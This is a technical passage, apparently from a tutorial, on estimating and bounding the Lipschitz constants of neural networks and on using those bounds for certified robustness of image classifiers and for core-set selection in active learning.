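With the corrected lemma, this gives a lower limit on α. When pixel values lie between 0 and 1, no two images are more than 1 apart in the max norm. Near-zero loss on two differently labelled images therefore requires αⁿ/√2 to be at least √2, so αⁿ must be at least 2. For sixteen layers, α must be at least about 1.04, which is far below the starting value of 77.

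Low cross-entropy requires a larger Lipschitz constant. If the network gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.99 on both images, then the logit of a exceeds that of b by at least ln 99, or 4.6, at $x_1$, and the logit of b exceeds that of a by at least 4.6 at $x_2$. The difference between the two logits therefore changes by at least 9.2 from one image to the other. This change is at most √2 times the 2-norm of the change in the logit vector, so the logits must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 9.2/(√2 D), or 6.5/D. At a probability of 0.9999 the requirement is about 13/D, and it keeps growing as the loss approaches zero.

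*Pay attention to your loss* finds that a 1-Lipschitz network cannot reach zero cross-entropy, and attributes the poor accuracy reported for such networks partly to the default scale of the logits in the loss. Chiron and colleagues describe the same limit in terms of confidence, explaining that a network with a low Lipschitz constant must spread its probability over several classes where classes lie close together, even if the correct label is certain.

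## Measuring how loose the bound is

The product bound for an untrained VGG-16 was in the tens of millions, but an upper bound alone is not enough to tell how sensitive a network is. Measuring how loose the bound is also requires a rate of change that the network actually reaches for some input. The bound and this rate often differ by a factor of two or three in small networks, but they can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude in deep ones.

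The comparisons below leave out softmax and the loss. Halving an upper bound for the logits gives an upper bound for the 2-norm loss. Halving a lower bound for the logits does not necessarily give a lower bound for the loss, because softmax may be nearly flat where the logits change fastest.

### Why the product is too large

Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, while the next layer leaves the first unchanged and multiplies the second by 10. Each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the product bound is 100. Together they multiply every change in the input by exactly 10, because each layer stretches only the direction that the other leaves unchanged.

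SeqLip, a method by Scaman and Virmaux that Luo and colleagues describe in their survey, corrects for this misalignment. Let u be the direction in which the first layer's most-stretched change comes out, and v the direction that the second layer stretches most, both of length 1. ReLU multiplies each entry of a change by some number $t_i$ between 0 and 1, so the share of the full product that survives is

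$$a=\max_{0\le t_i\le 1}\Big|\sum_i t_i\,u_i v_i\Big| .$$

If u and v are independent random directions with many entries, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel when every $t_i$ is 1. The worst ReLU pattern keeps only the positive terms. Their sum approaches 1/π, or about 0.32, because the absolute values of all the terms add up to about 2/π and the positive terms contribute half of that. A network with sixteen weighted layers has fifteen such junctions, which would shrink the product bound by a factor of π¹⁵, or about 29 million.

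That estimate is too optimistic for most networks. Luo and colleagues point out that the directions are not independent in practice. The calculation also assumes that each layer stretches one direction far more than any other. If r and r′ are the ratios of the second-largest to the largest singular value in the two layers, SeqLip's factor for the junction is

$$\sqrt{(1-r-r')\,a^2+r+r'+rr'} .$$

With a = 1/π, the factor is 0.54 when both ratios are 0.1. When both are 0.5, it is 1.12, which is no improvement on the plain product.

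ReLU also shrinks the product's estimate by blocking signals. Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured this effect in the convolutional layers of two trained image classifiers, AlexNet and GoogleNet. They compared random pairs of photographs and recorded the largest ratio of output change to input change, then repeated the test with every ReLU removed. The ratio rose from 0.0073 to 0.091 for AlexNet and from 0.048 to 1,100 for GoogleNet. Both networks were trained with ReLU, so the test does not predict how a network trained without it would behave.

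### Bounds from above and below

Since the Lipschitz constant K is the largest Jacobian norm over all inputs, the largest norm over a finite set of images S can never exceed it. This puts K between two computable numbers:

$$\max_{x\in S}\|J(x)\|_2\ \le\ K\ \le\ \prod_i\|W_i\|_2 .$$

The right-hand side is the product bound for a chain of weighted layers and ReLUs. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked both sides during training. They mainly wanted to know the network's sensitivity on and near real data, which they call the effective Lipschitz constant. If S consists of real data, this constant also lies above the left-hand side, and it may be well below K.

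Their largest test of the two bounds used ResNet-50 and 200,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection. The upper bound was already about 10²⁷ before training, and the gap between the two bounds reached about 40 orders of magnitude. Even the lower bound requires a lot of computation. Each Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, and evaluating one for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images would take almost as much computation as training the network.

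A gap of 40 orders of magnitude could mean that the upper bound is far too high or that the sample missed the inputs where the function is steepest. To look for steeper inputs, Khromov and Singh formed weighted averages of the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms. For ResNet18, a million of these averages shifted the distribution of norms upwards by a factor of less than two.

This is good evidence about inputs that resemble photographs, but weaker evidence about the global constant, because all averages of the 1,000 images lie in a space of at most 999 dimensions, while the input space has 150,528.

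Khromov and Singh searched more thoroughly on a toy problem, where they trained a small ReLU network to separate three overlapping classes of points in a 10 × 10 square.

| Measurement | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest Jacobian norm on the training points | 136 |
| Largest Jacobian norm on a million points across the square | 144 |
| Product bound | 389 |

The middle value stands in for the true constant, although it too comes from sampling. The estimate from the training points came within 6% of it because the network is steepest near the boundaries between classes, and some training points lie close to those boundaries. In two dimensions, a million points leave gaps of only about 0.01, but no sample could cover the space of photographs that densely.

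### Three figures for AlexNet

Zou and colleagues measured the sensitivity of AlexNet's convolutional layers in three ways.

| Measurement | Value |
|---|---|
| Product of the layers' constants | 2,510 |
| Largest Jacobian norm on 500 photographs | 1.44 |
| Largest ratio over a million pairs of photographs | 0.0073 |

The first figure is the product of the constants of the five convolutions. It does not appear to account for the overlap between AlexNet's pooling windows. Including a factor of 2 for each of the two pooling layers before the last convolution would raise it to about 10,000.

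The second figure is a true lower bound on the global constant. Zou and colleagues computed the Jacobian at each image by deleting the rows and columns of each layer's matrix that ReLU and max-pooling switch off for that image, then multiplying what remained. This accounts for both misalignment and blocked signals, and gives a much smaller value than the product bound. But the result depends on which images are sampled. Images of random noise had much smaller Jacobian norms than photographs of a tench, a kind of fish.

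The ratio between pairs of photographs is smaller still, by a factor of about 200. Two photographs are usually far apart, and the change between them rarely follows the direction in which the network is most sensitive. Zou and colleagues also moved one image along its most sensitive direction and found that the ratio reached the Jacobian norm only for very small steps. The pairwise ratio is therefore a poor estimate of the Lipschitz constant, although it describes how differently the network responds to two typical photographs. For GoogleNet, the pairwise ratio was 0.048, while the product bound was about 10¹³.

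These numbers also depend on how the pixel values are scaled. Zou and colleagues used values from 0 to 255, and rescaling them to the range 0 to 1 would multiply all three AlexNet figures by 255. Avant and Morgansen applied SeqLip to all of AlexNet, including its fully connected layers, and obtained 174 million. The two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

### What theory adds for random networks

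For fully connected ReLU networks with d inputs and random weights from the variant of He initialisation described above, theorems can replace sampling.

*Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* proved in 2023 that the constant of a network with one hidden layer is within a fixed factor of √d. For deeper networks that are wide enough, the constant is at least √d/4 with high probability. In the usual version of He initialisation, this lower bound corresponds to about 1/4 at any depth. The paper's upper bound is multiplied by 3√2 for every hidden layer, or by 2.6 billion for fifteen layers. The gap between the two bounds left open whether the true constant grows exponentially with depth, as the product bound does.

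For very wide networks with L hidden layers and no biases, Dirksen and colleagues settled in 2025 how the Lipschitz constant grows with depth, proving that it grows as √ln(eL). They also found that the 2-norm of the gradient at a single fixed input is smaller than the Lipschitz constant by at most a factor of about √ln(eL), up to a fixed constant. This supports using Jacobian norms as estimates for such networks before training. With biases drawn from, say, a normal distribution, their best upper bound grows as √L, so the growth rate is less settled but still far from exponential.

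Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks on MNIST1D, a small one-dimensional version of a handwritten-digit dataset. With a hidden width of 256, the lower bound rose 63-fold during training and the upper bound 66-fold. With a width of 65,536, the lower bound rose 40-fold and the upper bound 10-fold. A Lipschitz constant measured at initialisation is therefore a poor estimate of the constant after training, even for a very wide network.

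### Exact computation

A ReLU network is linear wherever the set of active neurons stays the same, so its exact Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm among its linear pieces. A network with n hidden neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, although many of them never occur.

Scaman and Virmaux proved that finding the exact constant is NP-hard. According to Luo and colleagues, Jordan and Dimakis showed that even approximating it is hard, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems require exponential time.

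Branch and bound often avoids checking most of the pieces. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extended an earlier branch-and-bound algorithm from ReLU to any piecewise linear activation, including GroupSort and max-pooling.

1. It starts with the whole input region and finds the neurons that may switch state within it.
2. It computes an upper bound on the Jacobian norm by giving each undecided neuron a range of possible slopes.
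3. It takes the region with the highest upper bound and splits it according to the state of one undecided neuron.
4. It discards any region whose upper bound is below a value already reached elsewhere.
5. When a region has no undecided neurons, the network is linear there and one matrix norm gives the exact answer.

Stopping the calculation early still gives guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. On twenty small ReLU networks trained to compute |x|, the exact constant averaged 1.15 and the product bound averaged 3.12. Each calculation took about 0.03 seconds.

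The computing time rises steeply with network size. Computing the exact constant took almost eleven hours for a network with 44 hidden ReLU neurons, trained to predict bicycle rentals. The constant was 10,802, about a third of the product bound of 30,848. For the GroupSort version of the same network, the computation did not finish within 24 hours. For comparison, the first convolution of VGG-16 alone has 65,536 outputs for a 32-by-32 image. Splittgerber expects branch and bound to handle only the smallest convolutional networks unless future versions exploit the structure of convolutions.

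Restricting the inputs to a smaller region can lower the Lipschitz constant and the time needed to compute it. For a GroupSort network with 48 hidden neurons that predicts wine quality, the global constant was 4.23 and took about six minutes to compute. With every input limited to between −0.1 and 0.1, the constant was 3.32 and took five seconds.

### Semidefinite programs

LipSDP, a method by Fazlyab and colleagues, gives up exactness in return for polynomial running time. Write Δy for the change in a neuron's input and Δz for the change in its output after ReLU. Since the output moves in the same direction as the input and by no more than the input does,

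$$\Delta z\,(\Delta y-\Delta z)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

LipSDP multiplies this inequality for each neuron by a non-negative weight λ and adds the results. It then finds the smallest t for which the combined inequality guarantees that the squared output change is at most t times the squared input change, so √t is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Choosing the best weights is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues.

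The network |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), whose product bound is twice its true constant of 1, shows the gain. For LipSDP, let x now stand for the change in the input, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the changes in the two ReLU outputs. With the same weight λ for both neurons, the condition is that

$$t x^2-(z_1+z_2)^2-2\lambda\big[z_1(x-z_1)+z_2(-x-z_2)\big]\ \ge\ 0$$

for all values of x, z₁ and z₂. Setting s = z₁ + z₂ and d = z₁ − z₂ turns the left-hand side into

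$$t x^2-2\lambda x d+\lambda d^2+(\lambda-1)s^2 .$$

This is never negative if λ is at least 1 and t is at least λ. The smallest values that satisfy this are t = λ = 1, which give a bound of 1, the exact constant. The product bound assumes that both neurons can pass the same change at full strength, whereas the inequalities account for the neurons' opposite signs.

The original LipSDP handles neither pooling nor large convolutions. Pauli and colleagues developed GLipSDP, a version that handles both and replaces one large matrix condition with a smaller one for each layer. The table compares semidefinite bounds with exact constants from Splittgerber and with sampled lower bounds from Pauli and colleagues.

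| Network | Exact constant or lower bound | Semidefinite bound | Product bound | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality, 24 hidden ReLU neurons | 1.74 (exact) | 1.84 | 5.86 | 27 s | Splittgerber |
| Shellfish age, 32 hidden ReLU neurons | 11.21 (exact) | 11.22 | 14.27 | 31 s | Splittgerber |
| Shellfish age, 32 hidden GroupSort neurons | 4.49 (exact) | 8.83 | 10.41 | 0.02 s | Splittgerber |
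| Digits, 18-layer fully connected residual network | 13.3 | 13.6 | 26.0 | 229 s | Pauli and colleagues |
| Digits, 18-layer convolutional residual network | 15.3 | 101 | 343 | 89 s | Pauli and colleagues |
| Digits, 4 convolutions and 3 fully connected layers | 5.1 | 22.2 | 55.2 | 4 h | Pauli and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 6 convolutions and 2 fully connected layers | 31 | 1,273 | 2,057 | 7.5 h | Pauli and colleagues |

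The semidefinite bounds are almost exact for the fully connected ReLU networks and much looser for convolutional ones. Pauli and colleagues could not analyse the last two networks whole because the computation ran out of memory on a 32-gigabyte computer. They split each network into parts and multiplied the parts' bounds, which reintroduces some of the looseness of the product bound.

For the CIFAR-10 network, LipLT gave a bound of 787, which is tighter than the split program's and took less computation. LipLT rewrites ReLU as x/2 + |x|/2 so that the linear halves of successive layers combine into one matrix. Its bound is still 25 times the sampled lower bound, and the true constant could lie anywhere between the two. Pauli and colleagues trained these networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to keep their constants low. Networks trained without it may have larger gaps.

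The "neuron" version of LipSDP, with one weight per neuron, is the one to use for a guarantee. The "network" version also couples pairs of neurons, which appears to make the bound tighter, but its result can fall below the true Lipschitz constant. For the wine network in the table it gave 1.30, while the exact constant is 1.74. For the bicycle network it gave 5,895 instead of 10,802.

### Propagating a local bound

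Avant and Morgansen reach much larger networks by bounding the change around one image at a time. Their method starts with a ball of radius ε around the image and passes it through the layers. For each neuron, it computes the highest input that any point in the ball could produce:

$$\bar y=y_0+\varepsilon\,\|a\|_2 .$$

Here y₀ is the neuron's input for the original image and a is the list of its incoming weights. If ȳ is not positive, ReLU outputs zero throughout the ball and the method removes that neuron. If y₀ is negative but ȳ is positive, the neuron gets a factor of ȳ/(ȳ − y₀). For example, if y₀ = −1 and ȳ = 2, the neuron's output changes by at most two thirds as much as its input does. Neurons that are active for the original image keep a factor of 1.

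The layer's bound is the spectral norm of its weight matrix after applying these factors. Multiplying ε by this bound gives the radius for the next layer. The result limits how far the output can move from the output for the original image, but not how far apart the outputs for two other points in the ball can be. This local constant is therefore a little weaker than the one Jordan and Dimakis define.

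Computing a bound for one image and one radius on one graphics card took 16 seconds for AlexNet and 52 minutes for VGG-16. SeqLip had not finished on VGG-16 after 48 hours, and LipSDP ran out of memory on every network larger than a seven-layer digit classifier.

For small radii, the local bounds were far below the product bound. Using them, Avant and Morgansen could rule out a change of class for perturbations about 100 times as large as the product bound allowed on the digit classifier, and about 11 times as large on an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network. As the radius grows, fewer neurons stay inactive throughout the ball, and the local bound approaches the product bound. The local bound removes some of the slack from ReLU but none of the slack from misaligned directions, because it still multiplies one norm per layer.

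The choice of method therefore depends mainly on the size of the network. Branch and bound suits networks with a few dozen neurons, and semidefinite programs suit small convolutional networks. For networks the size of VGG-16, local propagation is the practical option of the three, but it requires a separate calculation for each image.

### Sampling cannot certify

A sampled Jacobian norm proves that the Lipschitz constant is at least that large. It can never prove that the constant is no larger. Consider a network with two ReLU neurons that computes

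$$f(x)=10^6\big[\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-10^{-6})\big].$$

A function that rises linearly from 0 to 1 over an interval one millionth wide and is flat everywhere else has a Lipschitz constant of a million. But a thousand random inputs between 0 and 1 have only about a 0.1% chance of including a point where the slope is not zero.

A grid of sample points can also miss the steepest places in a trained network. Splittgerber used five million grid points to find starting values for branch and bound. For the wine network with 24 ReLU neurons, the grid gave 1.68, close to the exact constant of 1.74. For the one with 48 GroupSort neurons, it gave only 1.63, while the exact constant is 4.23. With eleven inputs, five million points allow only about four values per input.

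CLEVER, a method that Luo and colleagues describe, is meant to correct for large gradients that sampling misses. It samples gradients around an image, fits a probability distribution to the largest ones and uses the distribution's upper end-point to estimate the local Lipschitz constant. The estimate can exceed every sampled value but still be too low, in which case any calculation based on it will overstate how far the image can safely change.

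## Using the constant to guarantee one prediction

An upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant gives a distance within which no change to an image can alter the predicted class. This guarantee is called a certificate, and the distance is the certified radius. The certificate holds regardless of where the image came from or what caused the change.

### From the margin to a radius

Suppose the logits have a Lipschitz constant of at most K in the 2-norm, and the predicted class y leads every other class by at least M. For a correctly classified image, M is the margin. If a change δ to the image changes the logits by v, then v has 2-norm at most K‖δ‖₂. The lead over another class j changes by $v_y-v_j$, which is at most √2 times the 2-norm of v in size. The new lead is therefore at least $M-\sqrt2\,K\|\delta\|_2$, and the prediction stays the same whenever

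$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{M}{\sqrt2\,K}.$$

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this in 2018. Avant and Morgansen derive the same formula from the smallest change in the logits that makes two classes tie. That change moves each of the two logits M/2 towards the other, so its 2-norm is M/√2.

The certified radius can equal the true distance to the decision boundary. For example, a layer that maps a number x to the logits (x, −x)/√2 has K = 1, and its prediction changes at x = 0. At x = 0.5 the lead is 0.71, and both the certified radius and the true distance are 0.5.

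Other norms need a different divisor. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with known Lipschitz constants, gives the general formula. In the max norm the divisor is 2K, because the two logits can both change by the full amount the bound allows, in opposite directions. With the weight sums of the corrected lemma, the radius in the max norm is M/(2αⁿ).

Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a sharper version that treats the last layer separately. If K′ bounds the network before that layer, and $w_y$ and $w_j$ are the weight vectors of classes $y$ and $j$, the gap between their logits shrinks by at most $K'\|w_y-w_j\|_2$ per unit of distance the input moves. Dividing $y$'s lead over each other class $j$ by the rate for that pair, and taking the smallest result, gives a radius at least as large as the simple formula does with the product bound.

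### From the loss to a radius

Every misclassified image has a 2-norm loss of at least 1/√2, so a loss below 1/√2 proves that the prediction is correct. If an image has loss l, and the loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K_l$, the image stays correctly classified within

$$\frac{1/\sqrt2-l}{K_l}.$$

The corrected lemma gives $K_l = K/2$. The same argument works for cross-entropy, with $\log 2$ in place of $1/\sqrt{2}$ and a constant of $\sqrt{2}K$.

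The table applies all three formulas to the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct. The margin is 1, the 2-norm loss is 0.42 and the cross-entropy is 0.41. The table covers two networks, a small one constrained so that K = 1 and one with a product bound of 10²⁷, about the value Khromov and Singh found for ResNet-50 before training.

| Radius calculated from | K = 1 | K = 10²⁷ |
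|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.71 | 7.1 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| 2-norm loss | 0.57 | 5.7 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Cross-entropy | 0.20 | 2.0 × 10⁻²⁸ |

For a 32-by-32 colour image with pixel values between 0 and 1, changing every value by three of its 255 steps moves the image by 0.65. The margin certificate for the constrained network covers any such change. The certificates for the other network are useless because even a margin of a million would give a radius of only 7 × 10⁻²², far smaller than a one-step change to a single colour value.

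The radius from the 2-norm loss is never larger than the one from the margin if both use the same K. The logits can reach a tie by moving M/√2, and at a tie the loss is at least 1/√2. Softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, so the loss rises by at most M/(2√2) during that move. Dividing this bound by K/2 gives the margin radius, which is therefore an upper limit on the loss radius. The margin formula can also certify a prediction for an unlabelled image, because it doesn't require the label as the loss formula does.

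### Certificates for ordinary networks

Ordinary training usually gives very small certified radii. For one image and an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network, Avant and Morgansen certified a radius of 0.00039 with the product bound and 0.0042 with their local bound. The smallest change they found that altered the prediction had size 2.6, so the true distance to the decision boundary is between 0.0042 and 2.6.

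Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated where this gap comes from in a small classifier for 28-by-28 greyscale images. The median certified radius was 0.012, while an attack typically needed a change of 0.97. They attributed a factor of about 40 to the difference between the product bound and the global constant, 1.13 to the difference between the global and local constants, and 1.82 to the remaining gap. These factors are estimates because the researchers approximated the true constants using sampled gradients.

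If a network is steep, a small perturbation can erase even a large margin. Brau and colleagues compare a standard ResNet-56 with a constrained network on a CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet's margin is 10.2 but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The constrained network has a margin of only 0.34, which gives a certified radius of about 0.24.

Randomised smoothing can certify an ordinary network without a bound on its constant. It adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes a vote among the predictions. Brau and colleagues explain that this is also a Lipschitz certificate. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the vote shares of the top two classes. Applying the inverse of the normal distribution function, $\Psi^{-1}$, to each vote share gives a score with constant 1/σ, so the radius is

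$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A)-\Psi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. The true vote shares have to be estimated by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. According to *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), the sampling takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network per image.

### Training for a larger radius

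Tsuzuku and colleagues introduced Lipschitz-margin training, which makes the certificate part of the training objective. The user chooses a target radius c. The method adds √2 cK to every logit except the correct one, then computes the usual loss. After this addition, the correct class still has the largest logit only if the margin exceeds √2 cK, which means the certified radius exceeds c. Training can achieve this by increasing the margin or by reducing K.

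Estimating K takes about as much computation as adding one more image to each batch. If c is too large, the best the network can do is give the same output for every image.

On the small classifier, the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. Changing one pixel moves a greyscale image by at most 1, so for more than half of the test images, no single-pixel change could alter the prediction. The typical ratio of the smallest successful attack to the certified radius fell from about 80 to 1.72.

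The method was less effective on a 16-layer network for photographs of house numbers. More than half of the test images had a certified radius above 0.029, and accuracy was 96.4%, compared with 98.3% with ordinary weight decay. After changing some layers and setting c = 0.1, Tsuzuku and colleagues raised the median radius above 0.08, but accuracy dropped to 86%.

### Layers with a constant of 1

Most later work fixes K in advance by giving every layer a constant of 1. The usual choice for the weighted layers is an orthogonal matrix, which satisfies WᵀW = I and so preserves the length of every input:

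$$\|Wx\|_2^2=x^{\top}W^{\top}Wx=\|x\|_2^2 .$$

Orthogonal layers also make the product bound tighter. An orthogonal layer stretches no direction more than any other, so misaligned layers no longer make the product too large. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to train such layers.

- A penalty on the difference between WᵀW and I pulls the weights towards an orthogonal matrix. Cisse and colleagues used this in their Parseval networks. The weights end up only close to orthogonal, so the constant is not guaranteed to be 1.
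- A formula can turn any matrix of trainable numbers into an orthogonal one. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is always orthogonal. For a 2 by 2 matrix θ, it is a rotation. Training adjusts θ freely, and the layer uses the result.
- The training algorithm can start from an orthogonal matrix and take only steps that keep it orthogonal.

For convolutions, the formula can be applied to the small matrix at each frequency. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with reflections, which reverse some directions and leave the others unchanged. The paper's network, BRONet, constrains its first few layers only approximately, because this improved training.

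LipNeXt uses no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with periodic padding preserves the length of every input only if its filter has one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image. The theorem holds only when the image is large enough compared with the filter, a condition they leave out. On a signal of three entries, for example, the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves every length. LipNeXt shifts a quarter of its channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%.

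Networks constrained to a Lipschitz constant of 1 still need a loss that rewards large margins, because their margins may otherwise be too small to give useful certificates. One option is max(0, √2 Kε − M), which is zero only if the image is correctly classified with a certified radius of at least ε.

Serrurier and colleagues constrain each logit separately to a Lipschitz constant of 1. The top logit's lead over the runner-up can then shrink by at most 2 per unit of change in the input, so the certified radius is half that lead. The full vector of logits may have a constant above 1, so the √2 formula with K = 1 would be wrong for this design.

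It is unclear how much accuracy a network must lose to satisfy the constraint. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual ReLU networks with a constant of 1 can approximate any function with that constant on a bounded, closed set of inputs. But the proof covers only functions with a single output, and it does not show that training will find a good approximation.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

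Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on unchanged images. Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with BRONet and earlier constrained networks. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent.

| Network | Extra generated images | Clean | ε = 36/255 | ε = 72/255 | ε = 108/255 |
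|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The extra training images come from an image generator. They help both networks, but Brau and colleagues report that the benefit grows only logarithmically, with each doubling of the training set adding about 5% to certified accuracy.

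ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, is much harder.

| Network | Extra generated images | ε | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | no | 36/255 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | yes | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion weights | no | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion weights | no | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The last two rows show separate networks, each trained for its own radius. At radius 36/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a percentage point above the best BRONet result, although LipNeXt has about 23 times as many weights. However, LipNeXt was trained without generated images. At radius 1, the best earlier constrained network in the comparison reached 14.2% certified accuracy.

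These radii are small. A radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, covers a change of one step in up to 1,296 colour values. That is less than half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image and under 1% of those in an ImageNet image of the usual 224 by 224 pixels. Changing every value in the ImageNet image by one step moves it by about 1.5, more than even the larger radius.

### Object detection

An object detector is harder to certify than a classifier because it must also locate each object. Lébé and colleagues tested their LipSSD detector with attacks instead of certifying it. Its box-prediction part is unconstrained, and the later steps that compare and discard overlapping boxes complicate any guarantee.

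The scores below are mean average precision out of 100, where a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one enough. The attack is designed to make the detector miss objects, using changes with a 2-norm of at most 3 for Pascal VOC and at most 1 for the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Standard detector, clean | Standard, attacked | LipSSD, clean | LipSSD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC (everyday photographs) | 78.7 | 2.2 | 56.6 | 37.4 |
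| KITTI (road scenes) | 79.8 | 32.7 | 76.8 | 75.9 |
| LARD (runways) | 95.1 | 16.0 | 94.8 | 47.7 |

The constraint lowers clean accuracy only slightly on the road and runway images, but by 22 points on Pascal VOC. The results under attack are encouraging, but a stronger attack could lower them. LipSSD takes about twice as long to train as the standard detector, but needs no extra computation when it runs.

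### Limits of a certificate

A certificate covers only changes that are small in the chosen norm. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large 2-norm change, even though a person would barely notice the shift. A certificate in one norm can also be weak in another. The median 2-norm radius of 1.02 from Lipschitz-margin training guarantees a radius of only 0.036 in the max norm. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that a slower method had certified a max-norm radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of images on the same network design.

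A certificate also does not show that the original prediction is right. If the network confidently classifies a dog as a cat, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every nearby image. A network that outputs the same logits for every image, with "cat" always highest, has an infinite certified radius.

The guarantee can also fail if K is underestimated, for example because power iteration stopped early. The radius is inversely proportional to K, so it would then be too large. Small errors multiply across layers. If 32 layers each had a norm of 1.01 instead of 1, the product bound would be 1.37, and a certificate based on K = 1 would overstate the radius by 37%. Brau and colleagues raise this concern about LipNeXt, which trains with low-precision arithmetic but restores its matrices to orthogonality after each pass through the data.

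Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, found exploitable errors in the published code for GloRo, an earlier certified training method. According to Brau and colleagues, one demonstration produced a model that was certified at radius 1.58 on 98.42% of handwritten-digit test images, even though attacks within that distance succeeded. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement for fully connected ReLU networks and used a program verifier to prove its code correct. The proof rules out rounding errors in the certification step, but some other floating-point problems remain.

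## Using the constant to bound the loss on unlabelled images

Sener and Savarese (Theorem 1) use a Lipschitz constant to bound the core-set gap, the difference between a network's average loss on the whole pool and on the labelled images. The bound depends on the covering radius, the largest distance from a pool image to its nearest labelled one.

They focus on the core-set gap because the expected loss on new images is at most the sum of three terms: the error from using the pool to estimate that loss, the average loss on the labelled images, and the gap. They argue that convolutional networks usually keep the first two small, so the choice of images should aim to reduce the gap.

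### Theorem 1

Suppose the pool has N images and C classes, and the labelled images cover it with radius δ. Let $\eta_c(x)$ be the probability that image x has label c. This allows for images that people might label differently. The theorem makes four assumptions.

- The images and their labels are independent draws from one distribution.
- For any fixed label, the loss lies between 0 and L and has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K_l$.
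- Each label probability $\eta_c$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K_\eta$.
- The trained network has zero loss on every labelled image.

Then, with probability at least 1 − γ,

$$\text{core-set gap}\ \le\ \delta\,(K_l+K_\eta L C)+L\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{2N}} .$$

The last term accounts for randomness in the labels and is usually small. For 50,000 images, L = √2 and γ = 0.05, it is about 0.008.

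The number of labelled images does not appear in the bound. As Sener and Savarese point out, a new label helps only if it reduces the covering radius.

### The proof

Take an unlabelled image x and a labelled image s within distance δ of it. The expected loss on x is the average of its loss over all possible labels, weighted by each label's probability. The proof replaces x with s in two steps.

The first step swaps the label probabilities of x for those of s. Each of the C probabilities changes by at most $K_\eta\delta$ and multiplies a loss of at most L, so the swap costs at most $\delta K_\eta LC$. The second step swaps the losses on x for the losses on s. Each changes by at most $K_l\delta$, and the probabilities sum to 1, so this costs at most $\delta K_l$. Together,

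$$\sum_c \eta_c(x)\,l(x,c)\ \le\ \sum_c \eta_c(s)\,l(s,c)+\delta K_l+\delta K_\eta LC .$$

The sum over s is zero by assumption, so the expected loss on any pool image is at most $\delta(K_l+K_\eta LC)$. The actual labels may give a higher loss than expected, and the last term of the theorem accounts for this. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded numbers is likely to be from its expected value.

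For example, let L = 1, $K_l$ = 2, $K_\eta$ = 1 and δ = 0.1. Ignoring the small chance term, the bound is 0.1 × (2 + 2) = 0.4 with two classes and 0.1 × (2 + 10) = 1.2 with ten. The ten-class bound is vacuous because the loss never exceeds 1.

Equilbey points out that the proof works for any selection rule that does not use the labels of the images it leaves out, including random sampling. The proof also doesn't require the triangle inequality, so it applies to any measure of dissimilarity for which the two Lipschitz conditions hold.

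### k-center and k-medoids selection

Sener and Savarese make the bound small by minimising the covering radius. This is the k-center problem, which is NP-hard, but a greedy method gets within a factor of two of the smallest possible radius. The method repeatedly labels the image that is farthest from its nearest labelled image.

They then refine the greedy solution by searching between the greedy radius and half of it, using an integer program to test whether each radius is achievable. The program can leave up to one unlabelled image in 10,000 uncovered, so that a few outliers do not determine the radius. This hardly weakens the theorem, because the uncovered images add at most 0.0001L to the average loss.

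To choose 5,000 images, computing the distances took about 104 seconds, the greedy method 2 seconds and the refinement 244 seconds. On CIFAR-100, the refinement improved accuracy slightly.

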